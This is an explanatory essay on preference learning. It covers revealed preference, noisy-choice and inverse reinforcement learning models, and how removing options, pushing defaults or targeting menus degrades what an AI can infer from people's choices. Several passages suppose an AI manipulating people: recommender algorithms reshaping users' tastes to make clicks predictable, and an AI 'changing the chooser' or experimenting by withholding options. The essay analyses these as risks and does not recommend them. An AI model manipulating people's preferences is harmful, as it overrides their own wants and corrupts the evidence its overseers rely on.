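# Free human choices as evidence for an AI that learns preferences

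## What does a choice tell an observer about what someone wants?

Preference learning is the part of artificial intelligence concerned with systems that infer what people want from evidence about them. Most of that evidence consists of choices. A music service records which songs its listeners play and which they skip. Chatbot developers show people two replies to the same question, ask which is better, and train the chatbot on the answers. In both cases, the system treats a choice as a sign of a preference and acts on the preference it infers.

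Such systems often influence the choices they learn from. The music service controls which songs appear on the screen, in what order, and what plays if the listener does nothing. A more capable AI, managing someone's money or medical care, could remove options, push the person toward some of them, or change what the person wants. Any of this might make the person's choices less reliable evidence of their preferences. If so, an AI built to serve people's preferences would have a reason to leave them free to choose, apart from any duty to respect their freedom. Whether it has this reason depends first on what an observer can learn from a choice.

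### Revealed preference

Economists call the inference from choice to preference "revealed preference". If someone picks A when B was available, they infer that the person prefers A to B. The American economist Paul Samuelson introduced the theory in 1938, hoping to free the study of consumers from "any vestigial traces of the utility concept" (quoted in lecture notes by the economist Alan Isaac). Utility here means a number for how much satisfaction a person gets. In his Nobel lecture, *Maximum Principles in Analytical Economics* (1970), Samuelson recalled that by the mid-1930s utility theory was close to circular. Economists assumed that people acted to maximise their satisfaction, and counted whatever people did as maximising it. Samuelson wanted a claim that a record of prices and purchases could refute.

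Two shopping trips can be enough to show that a shopper's choices don't follow a fixed ranking. Suppose that in the first week a loaf costs £1 and a cheese £2, and she spends £7 on one loaf and three cheeses. She could have bought three loaves and one cheese for £5. In the second week the prices swap, and she spends £7 on three loaves and one cheese, although her old basket would have cost £5. She has chosen each basket when she could have afforded the other. No fixed ranking of the two baskets can produce these choices, which violate Samuelson's weak axiom of revealed preference.

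Kenneth Arrow later extended the rule from budgets to menus of any kind, and it is simpler in that form. Suppose a canteen offers soup, salad and pasta on Monday, and Ana takes the soup. On Thursday it offers soup, salad and fish. Under the weak axiom, she should not take the salad, because she chose soup over it on Monday and soup is still available. She may take the fish. Her choice on Monday gives no information about how she ranks fish, because fish was not in her choice set, the options she could pick from.

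With more than two options, a person can choose inconsistently without ever directly reversing a choice, for example by choosing A over B, B over C and C over A. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that an observer checking for consistency only has to look for cycles like this. As Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) state the theorem in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, a set of purchases fits a consumer who maximises a continuous, increasing utility function if and only if it contains no revealed preference cycle that includes a strict preference. This fully answers whether a record is consistent, but the method assumes rather than tests that the person's preferences stayed fixed between purchases.

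Each of these inferences depends on the option that the person turned down. If the canteen serves only soup, Ana takes soup whether she loves it or can barely stand it, so an observer learns nothing about how she ranks it against other foods. If she can also go hungry, the observer learns only that she prefers soup to hunger. Isaac mentions a less obvious version of the problem, which he takes from the economist Robert Pollak. If a household's spending grows much faster than prices change, each year's basket would have been unaffordable the year before. The budgets then never overlap in the way the test requires, so the household would pass whatever it wanted.

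A choice also depends on what the chooser believes about the options. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the can. To tell which, an observer needs some idea of what Ben believed as well as what was on the shelf.

The menu can also change what a choice means, which is a problem for the weak axiom. The entry on preferences in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a dinner guest, Erna, who politely declines the last apple in the bowl but would have taken it if there had also been an orange. Another guest stays for tea when the choice is tea or going home, but leaves in a hurry when the host also offers cocaine. Neither guest is confused, because the added option changed what taking the apple or staying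 would mean. An observer who recorded only what the guests chose, or who assumed that unchosen options make no difference, would misread both.

### Allowing for mistakes

The weak axiom is too strict for real people, who get distracted and sometimes order the wrong thing. AI researchers mostly use a noisy-choice model instead, also called Boltzmann rationality. It assumes that people pick better options more often, but not always. In the form that Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, give, the probability of a choice is proportional to the exponential of its expected value to the chooser. Written out over a whole choice set:

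P(A) = exp(β × value of A) ÷ the sum of exp(β × value) over every option in the choice set

The number β measures how reliably a person chooses the options they value more. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows without limit, the probability that they pick the option they value most approaches 1.

If soup is worth one unit more to Ana than salad and β is 1, she chooses soup with probability e/(e + 1), or about 73%. If β is 5, the probability is above 99%. An observer can use the same formula to infer her preference from her choices. Suppose the observer knows that β is 1 and gives equal probability to two hypotheses, that soup is better by one unit and that salad is better by one unit. Seeing Ana choose soup once raises the observer's probability that soup is better from 50% to 73%. Four soups and one salad bring the odds to about 20 to 1, or 95%. Those same five choices contradict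 each other under the weak axiom. If the canteen had served only soup, both hypotheses would have predicted soup with certainty, so the observer would still be at 50% however many lunches they saw.

This greater tolerance makes choices harder to interpret. Only the product of β and the difference in value affects the probabilities, so a careful person who mildly likes soup and a careless one who loves it can leave the same record of choices. The observer also has to assume that people are trying to get what they like. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showing that an observer who prefers simpler explanations still can't rule out that people systematically choose what they like *least*. Nobody believes this of Ana, but her choices alone can't rule it out.

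The model treats people's mistakes as random noise, which averages out as the observer sees more lunches. But framing effects, loss aversion and misjudged probabilities bias choices in the same direction each time, so more data of the same kind only makes the observer more confident in the wrong answer. The model also assumes that the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on what else is on offer, which Erna's apple contradicts. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want richer models for reasons like these. The simple model is good enough here, as long as the conclusions drawn from it do not depend on all errors being random.

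### From single picks to behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning extends the inference from single choices to sequences of actions, because most of what people do does not look like choosing from a list. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward, which is a score for how good each outcome is, and the machine learns behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. In inverse reinforcement learning, the machine observes behaviour and infers what reward would explain it.

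A woman can walk home by the road in eight minutes or through the park in twelve. She chooses a direction at each corner, but the observer treats the whole route as one option, whose value is the sum of the rewards along it. If she usually goes through the park, it must be worth more to her than the four extra minutes. If she takes the road when it rains, the observer can refine that estimate. But if the road had been closed, her walk through the park would have shown nothing about how she ranks the two routes.

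The method keeps the old ambiguities and adds another. She may not care about the park and go there only to post her letters. de Font-Reaulx makes the same point with a woman who gets a flu vaccination. A naive learner concludes that she finds being vaccinated rewarding, when she actually values not having flu, so it fails to predict what she would do if a better way of avoiding flu came along.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) broadens the idea of a choice further. It treats demonstrations, comparisons between two options, pushing a robot's arm away and even switching the robot off as choices, often implicit, from a set of alternatives. To use a push as evidence of what the person wants, the robot needs a model of what else the person could have done, including leaving the robot alone.

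Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has made this way of learning a design principle. He proposed three principles in his book *Human Compatible* (2019) and restates them in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as far as possible, it starts out uncertain what they are, and "the ultimate source of information about human preferences is human behaviour." UC San Diego Today's *A Human-Centered Approach to Artificial Intelligence* states the last principle slightly more narrowly, with the evidence coming "through active choice".

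The second principle, that the machine is uncertain about its objective, changes what the machine should do only when further evidence may arrive. Russell points out that a machine that can never learn more about its objective can average over the possibilities and act as though the average were certain. For example, a travel agent who will never find out whether a client prefers the sea or the mountains just books the best compromise. In Russell's scheme, the further evidence is what people go on to do. He models the arrangement as an assistance game, in which a person and an AI share one goal that only the person knows. Unlike the observer on the street corner, this AI is a participant, and the person acts differently because it is there.

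### Three ways to interfere

A participant can do three things to a choice, and they enter the noisy-choice formula at different places.

It can *constrain* by removing options from the choice set. If an AI that plans Ana's meals stops offering fish, fish drops out of the sum in the formula's denominator, and Ana no longer chooses between fish and other foods.

It can *steer*, making some options more likely to be picked without removing any, through a default, a ranking, a suggestion or a price. For example, if soup is the default, it arrives unless she asks for something else. In the formula, soup gets a bonus unrelated to how much she likes it, and an observer who overlooks the bonus will mistake it for liking.

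The AI can also *change the chooser* by shifting the person's values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists habit and imitation of other people among the outside influences used to explain why preferences change, and an AI that selects a person's meals, news or company has some control over both. If it serves Ana salty food for a year and she comes to like it, her picks may accurately reflect her new taste but no longer reflect the taste she had before. Russell argues that social media algorithms already do something similar, because an algorithm rewarded for clicks does better if it makes people's clicking more predictable. He infers this from the incentive, and the support he cites is a magazine article that he co-wrote, so it is better treated as a mechanism to look for than as a measured effect.

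In practice the three overlap. An option on the fortieth page of results is formally available, but hardly anyone will see it. And people may come to prefer a default that stays in place long enough.

A *free choice* here means a choice among real alternatives whose outcome was not caused by the system that learns from it. This requires much less than political freedom. A prisoner who picks one of two library books makes a free choice in this sense, and an AI can learn something about his reading from it. The AI may learn almost nothing from a citizen with every legal right who accepts whatever it has pre-selected. Because the definition excludes only outcomes caused by the learning system, a choice influenced by an employer's default can still count as free, although that default can distort the evidence too.

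The evidential sense requires that Ana would have picked a different lunch if she had wanted something different. It doesn't require free will either. If her preferences completely determined her lunch, her choice would be better evidence, because the observer could read her preferences directly from it. A choice that nothing determined, not even her preferences, would be the β = 0 case and would be worthless as evidence.

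### The argument to be tested

With these terms in place, the case for an AI that leaves people free to choose runs as follows.

1. The AI aims to satisfy people's preferences.
2. It is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. People's choices are its evidence about them.
4. Controlling those choices, by constraining, steering or changing the chooser, degrades the evidence.
5. So the AI has a reason to leave choices open.

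Any of the premises could fail while the others hold, so each needs testing separately. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the first as a design goal and argue that an AI should instead follow standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant. The second may be true now but stop being true as the AI learns. The third is doubtful if people often have no settled preferences for a choice to reveal, or if the AI has other evidence of what they want. For example, everyone knows that de Font-Reaulx would rather not find a scorpion in his bedroom, though he has never had to flee one there. The fourth is doubtful wherever the AI knows exactly how it affected a choice and can correct for that. Even if all four hold, the conclusion gives the AI only one reason, which is as strong as the missing evidence is useful, and other reasons may outweigh it. Arithmetic and experiments can test the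 fourth premise more directly than the others.

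## How much evidence is lost when options are removed or a default is pushed?

The fourth premise is that controlling choices degrades the evidence, and information theory can measure by how much. Its unit is the bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Finding out which of n equally likely possibilities is true takes log₂ n bits.

### Removing options

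Suppose a canteen can serve soup, salad and pasta, and Ana always chooses by a fixed ranking of the three. If the observer considers the six possible rankings equally likely, learning the whole ranking takes log₂ 6, or 2.585 bits. When all three dishes are on offer, Ana's pick shows which is her favourite, which gives log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits. If the canteen drops pasta, her pick between soup and salad gives 1 bit, and if it serves only soup, her pick gives no information.

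These figures, which seem to favour leaving the menu alone, apply only to a first pick. If the full menu stays up all year and Ana takes soup every day, her later picks add nothing to the first. The observer is still missing 1 bit, which is whether she prefers salad to pasta, and could learn it from her choice on a single day without soup.

An observer could also learn Ana's whole ranking from a canteen that never served all three dishes at once. Her three picks would reveal it if the canteen offered soup and salad on Monday, salad and pasta on Tuesday, and soup and pasta on Wednesday. Serving only soup and salad every day would never give the observer more than 1 bit, and serving all three dishes every day would never give more than 1.585 bits. The amount the observer can learn therefore depends on whether the menu varies, not only on how many dishes it offers.

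Removing an option doesn't always help an observer learn someone's preferences. If Ana has already chosen soup from the full menu and the canteen then drops pasta, she takes soup again and the observer learns nothing new. Removing an option helps when it is the one she would have picked, which is also when she minds most. An AI that removed options in order to learn would be experimenting on her, and the downsides of that need to be weighed separately.

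If Ana makes mistakes, the observer learns a little more from the full menu, because she picks her second-best dish by accident more often than her worst. Suppose soup, salad and pasta are worth 2, 1 and 0 to her. Under the noisy-choice model with β at 1, she picks them about 67%, 24% and 9% of the time, and a few dozen lunches would usually show the ranking. An observer learns less from an unchanging menu when the person chooses more reliably. With β at 5, for example, Ana picks something other than soup only about once in 150 lunches. A single day without soup would usually show which of the other two she prefers, since she would take salad over pasta 99% of the time.

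As a general rule about removing options, then, the fourth premise is false. It does hold when the removal is permanent.

### Budgets that never cross

Economists ran into the same problem when they tested whether shoppers' choices were consistent. *The Nonparametric Approach to Demand Analysis* (Varian, 1982) showed how to test purchases against the condition in Afriat's theorem, recover preferences from them and forecast demand without assuming a particular formula for utility. But passing such a test is little evidence of consistency if no purchases could have failed it, as with Pollak's household, whose spending rose faster than prices.

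The shopper had £7 to spend on loaves and cheeses in each of two weeks, with the prices swapped in the second week. If she had had £20 in the second week instead, she could have afforded every basket from the first week. But she could not have afforded any basket that used up the £20 in the first week, when even the cheapest, ten loaves, would have cost £10. She therefore could not have contradicted herself, whatever she bought.

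If a shopper's budgets never cross, a test of her choices has no chance of exposing an inconsistency, and so has no power in the sense used in *The Power of Revealed Preference Tests* (Andreoni, Gillen and Harbaugh, 2013). Her purchases still show which basket she liked best on each budget, but one purchase cannot be used to check another. *Empirical Revealed Preference* (Crawford and De Rock, 2013) shows that very different preferences can fit a single purchase, and that the range narrows as purchases on other budgets are observed.

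Bronars (1987), in *The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization*, proposed the measure of power that Crawford and De Rock still described in 2013 as the most popular. It is the probability that a shopper would fail the test if she picked baskets at random from those that use up the budget. For the original two weeks at £7, that probability is one in nine. To fail, she would have to buy fewer than 2⅓ loaves in the week when bread is cheap and fewer than 2⅓ cheeses in the week when cheese is cheap, and each has a one-in-three chance.

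Andreoni and colleagues applied the measure to two laboratory experiments. In a study of generosity, random choosers would have failed 75% of the time, but 9% of real subjects failed. In a study of gambling, the figures were 91% and 44%. Crawford and De Rock, following the economist Reinhard Selten, score such results by subtracting the share of possible behaviour that would pass from the share of people who did. That gives 66 points for generosity (91 minus 25) and 47 for gambling (56 minus 9), so in both studies people passed more often than random choosers would have.

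Budgets also have to cross near the baskets people want. In an example from Andreoni and colleagues, random choosers would fail a consistency test about 12% of the time on a certain pair of budgets. When the researchers mixed and matched the choices of two hypothetical subjects on the same budgets, the failure rate was 25% for one set of choices and zero for another. The second case resembles dropping pasta from the menu of someone who always takes soup.

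The consistency test rules out even less behaviour when there are many goods. *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* (Crawford and Tian, 2026) starts from two crossing budgets on which 82% of possible behaviour passes the test. Adding a third good raises that to 95%. The paper then simulates shopping with prices that vary as much as those paid by 2,100 households in Denver. With ten shopping trips, over 90% of possible behaviour passed once there were nine goods. Even with fifty trips, 95% passed once there were twenty. A shopper fails the test only if at least one of her baskets is weighted heavily towards goods that were relatively cheap on another trip. When there are many goods, nearly all ways of dividing a budget spread the money too thinly for that.

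These percentages treat every way of dividing a budget as equally likely. People don't shop that way, so the percentages describe the test more than the shoppers. Still, an AI that watched someone buy from thousands of products would almost always find a consistent record, and could conclude very little from it. Extra assumptions can make a consistent record more informative. With 24 goods and ten trips, virtually all possible purchase records pass, but if the goods fall into six groups of four and preferences within each group don't depend on the other groups, at most 7% pass. The AI's inferences are then only as reliable as the grouping.

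### One environment, many rewards

The same gap appears when the evidence is a sequence of actions. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, called it degeneracy, meaning that a large set of rewards would make the observed behaviour the best possible. In the extreme case, a reward that is the same for everything makes all behaviour equally good, so it fits any record. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward that most sharply separates the person's actions from the alternatives. This lets the machine settle on a reward but adds no evidence that the reward is right.

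Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly how much a person's choices leave undetermined about her rewards. They considered a person who follows the noisy-choice model and an observer who knows precisely how often she takes each action in each situation, or state. With n states and k actions, the observer must find n × k rewards. The person's behaviour supplies only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1, so one number per state remains undetermined. With five street corners and three directions at each, for example, the observer has ten numbers from which to infer fifteen rewards.

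The rewards that fit her behaviour all have this form:

reward(s, a) = (1/β) × log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × expected v(next state)

Here π(a|s) is the probability that she takes action a in state s, and γ is a discount factor below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The term v(s) is the total value she expects from state s onwards. For any values of v the observer chooses, there is a reward that explains her behaviour perfectly. So the observer still can't tell whether the woman walks home through the park because she likes it or only to post her letters.

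If the postbox moves, the two explanations predict different walks. Cao and colleagues proved more generally that if an observer sees behaviour in two sufficiently different environments with the same reward, only one reward fits, apart from a constant that never affects any choice. The environments can differ in where actions lead or in how heavily the person discounts the future.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned "sufficiently different" into a condition that an observer can check. For each action, the observer computes I − γT in both environments, where I is the identity matrix and T is the table of probabilities of moving from one state to another, and sets the two results side by side. The observer then stacks the rows for all the actions. The observer can identify the reward,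 up to the constant, if and only if the resulting matrix has rank 2n − 1. The rank is the number of independent equations. There are 2n unknowns, one value of v per state in each environment, and the equation that is always missing corresponds to the constant.

In any world with more than one state, the condition requires both a choice of actions and two environments that differ. If the person has only one action in each state, the matrix has n rows, too few to reach rank 2n − 1. If the two environments are identical, the rank can't exceed n, however many actions she has.

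The result also assumes that the observer knows how both environments work, how heavily the person discounts the future and how reliably she chooses. Her reward must stay the same in both environments, so the method would fail if an AI changed her tastes along with her surroundings. Cao and colleagues warn that if the two environments differ only slightly, small errors in measuring behaviour can become large errors in the inferred reward.

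Rolland and colleagues proved that no number of environments is enough if the world contains something, such as the weather, that changes regardless of what the person does. The woman's walks can show that rain makes the park less attractive than the road, but not how much she would like the rain to stop, since nothing she does would stop it. This often doesn't matter, and Rolland and colleagues give conditions under which a learner can act optimally in a new environment without knowing the full reward. It would matter for an AI with powers that people lack, such as control over the weather, because the AI couldn't learn from years of her walks home whether she wanted rain.

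### Obvious decisions reveal little

An available option adds nothing to the evidence if nobody would choose it. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) gives the example of an official deciding whether to quarantine a traveller. If a perfectly accurate test shows that the traveller is healthy, any official would let them go, so the decision reveals nothing about how a particular official weighs freedom against public health. If the traveller has symptoms and no test result, officials with different priorities will decide differently.

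Laidlaw and Russell analyse a doctor in an emergency room who must decide whether to treat patients for heart attacks. Let c be the cost of treating someone who isn't having one, and 1 − c the cost of failing to treat someone who is. The doctor does best by treating every patient whose probability of a heart attack is at least c. If the doctor treats at 10% and above, c is 0.1, which means that a missed heart attack counts as nine times worse than an unnecessary treatment. An observer can learn c by finding the probability at which the decisions switch. To get within ε of the right answer, with a chance of failure no greater than δ, it is enough to see this many decisions:

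m = ln(2/δ) ÷ (p × ε)

The number p measures how common cases near the threshold are. If patients' risks were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, p would be 1, and an observer would need 74 decisions to estimate c to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If borderline patients were a tenth as common, the observer would need about 740. If every patient either clearly was or clearly wasn't having a heart attack, p would be 0 and no number of decisions would be enough. Laidlaw and Russell also proved that no method can improve on this formula by more than a constant factor.

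An AI could therefore destroy evidence without removing any option or pushing anyone. Suppose a hospital's AI decides the borderline cases and leaves the clear ones to the doctors. The doctors still choose freely, but their decisions no longer show how they weigh one kind of mistake against the other, which is the information the AI needs for the borderline cases. A perfect diagnostic test would also eliminate this evidence, but harmlessly, because no case would be in doubt and nobody would need to know the trade-off.

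The analysis also covers some doctors who decide badly. If a doctor looks only at blood pressure and heart rate, and the observer knows this, the same number of decisions is enough. If the observer doesn't know which information the doctor ignores, the number needed grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε, and the proof needs a further technical condition. All these results assume that the observer knows the true probabilities and that the doctor minimises expected cost. If a doctor overestimates every patient's risk, an observer who relies on the true probabilities will conclude that the doctor is unusually worried about missing heart attacks.

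### Pushing a default

Steering can mislead an observer as well as deprive it of evidence. Suppose half of people prefer A and half prefer B, and A is the default. Everyone who prefers A keeps it, and those who prefer B accept it 80% of the time. Then 90% of people end up with A, and an observer that ignores the default could wrongly infer that 90% prefer it.

An observer who knows all this can still learn something from each choice. Anyone who refuses the default must prefer B, so a refusal provides 1 bit of evidence. An acceptance provides only about 0.009 bits, because it raises the probability that the person prefers A from 50% to just 56%. Since 10% refuse and 90% accept, the average is 0.11 bits per choice, compared with 1 bit when there is no default. Refusals provide over nine-tenths of the remaining evidence.

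An observer that ignores the default concludes that 90% of people prefer A, and watching more people makes it more confident. The table shows how both problems grow with the strength of the default.

| Share of those preferring B who accept A | Bits per choice | Share who appear to prefer A | People needed for equal precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 50% | 1× |
| 20% | 0.61 | 60% | 1.5× |
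| 50% | 0.31 | 75% | 3× |
| 80% | 0.11 | 90% | 9× |
| 100% | 0 | 100% | No number is enough |

An observer who knows that only a fifth of those preferring B refuse the default can correct the misreading by multiplying the 10% who refused by five, which gives the true figure of 50%. Only more data can make up for the lost evidence. To estimate the share who prefer B to within 5 percentage points, the observer would need about 400 people with no default and 3,600 with this one. If everyone accepts the default, the same evidence is lost as if B had been removed from the menu.

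The correction depends on knowing accurately how strong the default is. Suppose 10% of people refuse default A and choose B. If the observer thought that 75% of those preferring B accept the default, it would conclude that 40% of people prefer B. If it thought 85% accept it, it would conclude that 67% do. The same refusal rate also fits a population in which everybody prefers B and 90% accept A anyway, so choices made under this default can't show which estimate is right. The observer needs some choices made without the default, or with a different one.

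Observing the same person repeatedly helps if their lapses of attention are independent of each other. In that case, someone who accepts A fourteen times in a row has about a 96% chance of preferring it. But if some people never look at the setting, their fourteenth acceptance provides no more evidence than their first.

### Mistaking what was on the menu

An AI that takes fish off Ana's menu can account for the removal by treating her choice of soup as evidence only that she prefers soup to salad. But if the part of the system that learns from her choices still treats fish as available, it will also infer that she prefers soup to fish.

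Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) studied this kind of error in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*. In their example, a shop sells two packs of peanuts. A shopper buys the one that costs more and holds fewer peanuts, because its flashy packaging caught her eye and she never noticed the other. A robot that assumes she considered both concludes that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

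One study simulated people demonstrating routes across small grids dotted with lava. Simulated robots then inferred what the people wanted, but assumed the wrong set of available routes. Each robot's performance was compared with that of a robot that was given the correct set. The median loss was zero, because the error often didn't change what the robot did, but the average loss varied widely with the kind of error.

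When the person could take the best route and the robot assumed so, mistakes about the other routes did little damage on average. Assuming too few options lowered the robot's reward by 0.04 points, and assuming too many raised it by 0.04. These effects are symmetric because, if the person would choose the same route from either set, swapping the real set with the assumed one turns a loss into an equal gain. Freedman and colleagues proved that the expected loss is exactly zero as long as mistakes in the two directions are equally likely, though a particular mistake can still do substantial damage.

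The damage was greater when the robot wrongly assumed that the best route was available to the person. If the robot's list also included all of the person's real options, the average loss was 0.23. If the list left out some of those options, the average loss was 2.06, and the worst case was nearly 25. In those cases, the route the person chose could be the worst on the robot's list. In one run, a person with two bad routes to choose from took the one with slightly less lava. The robot assumed that shorter and safer routes had been available, so it concluded that the person preferred a long route through lava.

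Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots should err towards assuming a large choice set, since that makes the worst kind of mistake less likely. The evidence for this is thin, with 24 runs for each kind of mistake, on toy grids and mostly with randomly generated options. The advice also swaps a severe error for a milder one, assuming too large a set, which is the robot's mistake in the peanut example. It helps least with this milder error, which an AI that steers people by ranking or display is most likely to make. Such an AI has a complete record of what it put on the screen but can only guess which options the person noticed.

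## What goes wrong when the AI decides who sees which options?

If an AI picks each person's menu by guessing their tastes, it can misread their choices even when it knows exactly what was on every menu. People who saw different menus will then tend to have different tastes, and when the AI compares their choices, it may attribute the differences to the menus.

### A restaurant that nobody orders from

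Wang (2026), in *Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus*, gives the example of a food-delivery platform with three restaurants. Aki sells sushi, Bella Napoli sells pizza, and Chiyo, which has just joined, sells high-end sushi that nobody orders online. Half the users are sushi lovers, who rank Aki first and Bella second. The other half are pizza lovers, who rank Bella first and Aki second. Both groups rank Chiyo last. Everyone sees Aki and Bella. The platform expects Chiyo to appeal to people who order sushi, so it shows Chiyo to 90% of sushi lovers and 10% of pizza lovers.

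With 1,000 users, the orders look like this:

| Menu | Sushi lovers (order from Aki) | Pizza lovers (order from Bella) | Aki's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aki, Bella | 50 | 450 | 10% |
| Aki, Bella, Chiyo | 450 | 50 | 90% |

Bayes' rule gives the same figures. The probability that someone is a sushi lover, given that they see Chiyo, is

(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

For someone who doesn't see Chiyo, it is

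(0.5 × 0.1) ÷ (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.1

Sushi lovers always order from Aki and pizza lovers never do, so these probabilities are also Aki's shares.

An analyst comparing the two menus would see Aki's share rise from 10% to 90% when Chiyo appears, even though no user would have ordered differently from the other menu. If the platform showed either menu to everyone, Aki would get 50% of the orders. The rise resembles the decoy effect known from marketing, in which a poor option makes a similar but better one more attractive. An AI that mistook it for that effect might start showing Chiyo to pizza lovers to sell them Aki's sushi, but this wouldn't change their orders.

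Tomlinson, Ugander and Benson (2021) named this bias in *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice*. They proved that it can't arise if menus are unrelated to who is choosing, or if everyone has the same preferences. So it doesn't arise when a canteen drops pasta on random days, or when a platform targets its menus at people who all want the same thing.

Every order in Wang's example is a free choice in the evidential sense. The platform didn't withhold anything that anyone wanted or push anyone towards sushi. The bias comes entirely from pooling the orders, so free individual choices don't guarantee good evidence about people in general.

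### Why tests of rationality stop working

Wang proved that perfectly rational people could have produced any record of menus and choices, however strange, if the menus they saw depended on their tastes. The proof uses an imaginary group of people for each option on each menu. Each group has as many people as chose that option from that menu in the record. They all like that option best of all, and the platform shows them only that menu. Everyone picks their favourite, and their choices match the record exactly.

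Economists test whether a population is rational by comparing choices across menus. One test is regularity, the rule that adding an option to a menu can't raise the share of people who choose one of the others. If people choose by fixed rankings and the menus are unrelated to their tastes, regularity must hold, so a violation is evidence against rationality. Once menus may depend on tastes, a violation could equally well come from the way menus were assigned, so the population can no longer fail the test, just like the shopper whose budgets never cross.

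The theorem applies to comparisons between people. If Ana's tastes are stable and she picks soup over salad on Monday but salad over soup on Thursday, she has contradicted herself, no matter who wrote the menus. But if her tastes vary from day to day and the AI adapts the menu to her mood, she is in effect a different person on each day, and the problem returns.

Tomlinson and colleagues had already proved a similar theorem for people who follow the noisy-choice model. Their proof assigns each menu its own kind of person, whose values reproduce how often people chose each option from that menu. Without targeted menus, a mixture of such people could never violate regularity, because adding an option increases the denominator of the noisy-choice formula and so lowers the probability of every other option. Wang's version shows that the result holds even if people make no mistakes.

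### How much it matters in practice

Tomlinson and colleagues looked for the bias in two surveys of how San Francisco residents travel to work and to the shops. Researchers often use these surveys to test models in which the available options change what people want. Among 1,661 commuters who could drive alone, share a car or take public transport, 72% drove alone. Among 829 who could also cycle, 83% drove alone. A gap this large would arise by chance less than once in 100 million times (Fisher's exact test). Either having the option to cycle makes people keener to drive, or the people who had it were different to begin with.

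The researchers used likelihood-ratio tests to separate these explanations. These tests check whether a more flexible model fits better than its flexibility alone would explain. Letting the menu influence preferences improved the log-likelihood, a measure of fit, by 85 points for commuting and 96 for shopping, both highly significant. When the models also accounted for respondents' traits, the gains fell to 20 and 29 points and were no longer significant (p = 0.08 and 0.36). The menu may still have a small real effect on commuting preferences, but differences between people explain most of the apparent effect.

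The way the surveys' menus were built supports the same conclusion. Nobody had recorded which options people considered, so the menus came from the respondents' other answers. Driving, for example, counted as an option only for people with a licence and a car in the household.

Analysts may not know that anyone tailored the menus. Tomlinson and Benson (2020), in *Learning Interpretable Feature Context Effects in Discrete Choice*, fitted a model to a well-known survey of car choices and found that trucks seemed to become more attractive when there were more trucks on the menu, as did vans and station wagons when there were more of them. Suspicious, they tracked down the original description of the data and learned that the survey's designers had matched the menus to each respondent's preferences. An influential paper that used the same data hadn't mentioned the matching.

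A short-video app provides a more direct measure, because it sometimes replaced a recommended video with one picked at random. *When Category Means Move* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares the two kinds of viewing for the same 12,472 users and 5,486 videos. On average, people watched 34% of a video when the recommender had chosen it and 13% when it was picked at random. An AI that ignored its own role in choosing the videos would overestimate people's general interest in them by a factor of 2.5. It would do better at ranking the 38 categories of video, since the rankings from recommended and random viewing had a correlation of 0.78 and shared seven of their top ten. The data don't include a video's position in the list, so placement may account for some of the gap.

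Assuming that everyone had the same options can lead to large errors. China's state tobacco company can't freely change its prices, so it makes cheap cigarettes scarce in richer areas, where smokers will pay for better ones. Liu and Luo (2025) show in *Demand Analysis under Price Rigidity and Endogenous Assortment* that an economist who assumes every smoker can buy every kind overstates how much income affects people's taste for expensive cigarettes, understates how strongly they respond to prices, and overestimates the effect of a tax rise on revenue by 58% to 74%. These figures depend on the assumption that the company maximises its profits, which Liu and Luo used to infer which cigarettes were available in each area because they couldn't observe this directly.

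### Weighting the choices

One fix is inverse probability weighting, which divides each choice by the probability that the person would see that menu. A sushi lover sees Chiyo with probability 0.9, so each of their orders from the longer menu counts as 1 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.11 orders. A pizza lover sees Chiyo with probability 0.1, so each of their orders from that menu counts as 10. The 450 sushi lovers and 50 pizza lovers who saw the longer menu then count as 500 people per group, and Aki's share comes out at the correct 50%.

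The correction makes the answer less precise, because half of it depends on 50 people. The 500 weighted orders are only as informative as about 180 orders from people chosen at random to see the menu.

Weighting also assumes that the analyst knows the probabilities or can estimate them well, that the recorded traits include everything about a person that affected which menu they saw, and that every probability is above zero. Tomlinson and colleagues think the assumption about traits is reasonable when a recommender builds the menus and the analyst has the same information as the recommender. It is much less reasonable when people assemble their own menus by clicking around an online shop.

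The researchers tried the method on hotel bookings from Expedia, treating each page of search results as a menu. Weighting sharply reduced the apparent importance of price. This is plausible, because if Expedia already shows people hotels in the right place and of the right quality, they may as well book the cheapest. An observer who ignored the selection would conclude that these customers care about little except price. But the researchers couldn't check the result against choices from randomly selected hotels, because nobody had shown customers such a selection. They also had to approximate the probability that Expedia would show each page.

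An AI that sets the menus itself is in a better position than an outside analyst. Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026) point out in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* that if a system picks its recommendations at random, with probabilities it sets from recorded information, nothing hidden influences who sees what. The system only has to log the probabilities along with the choices.

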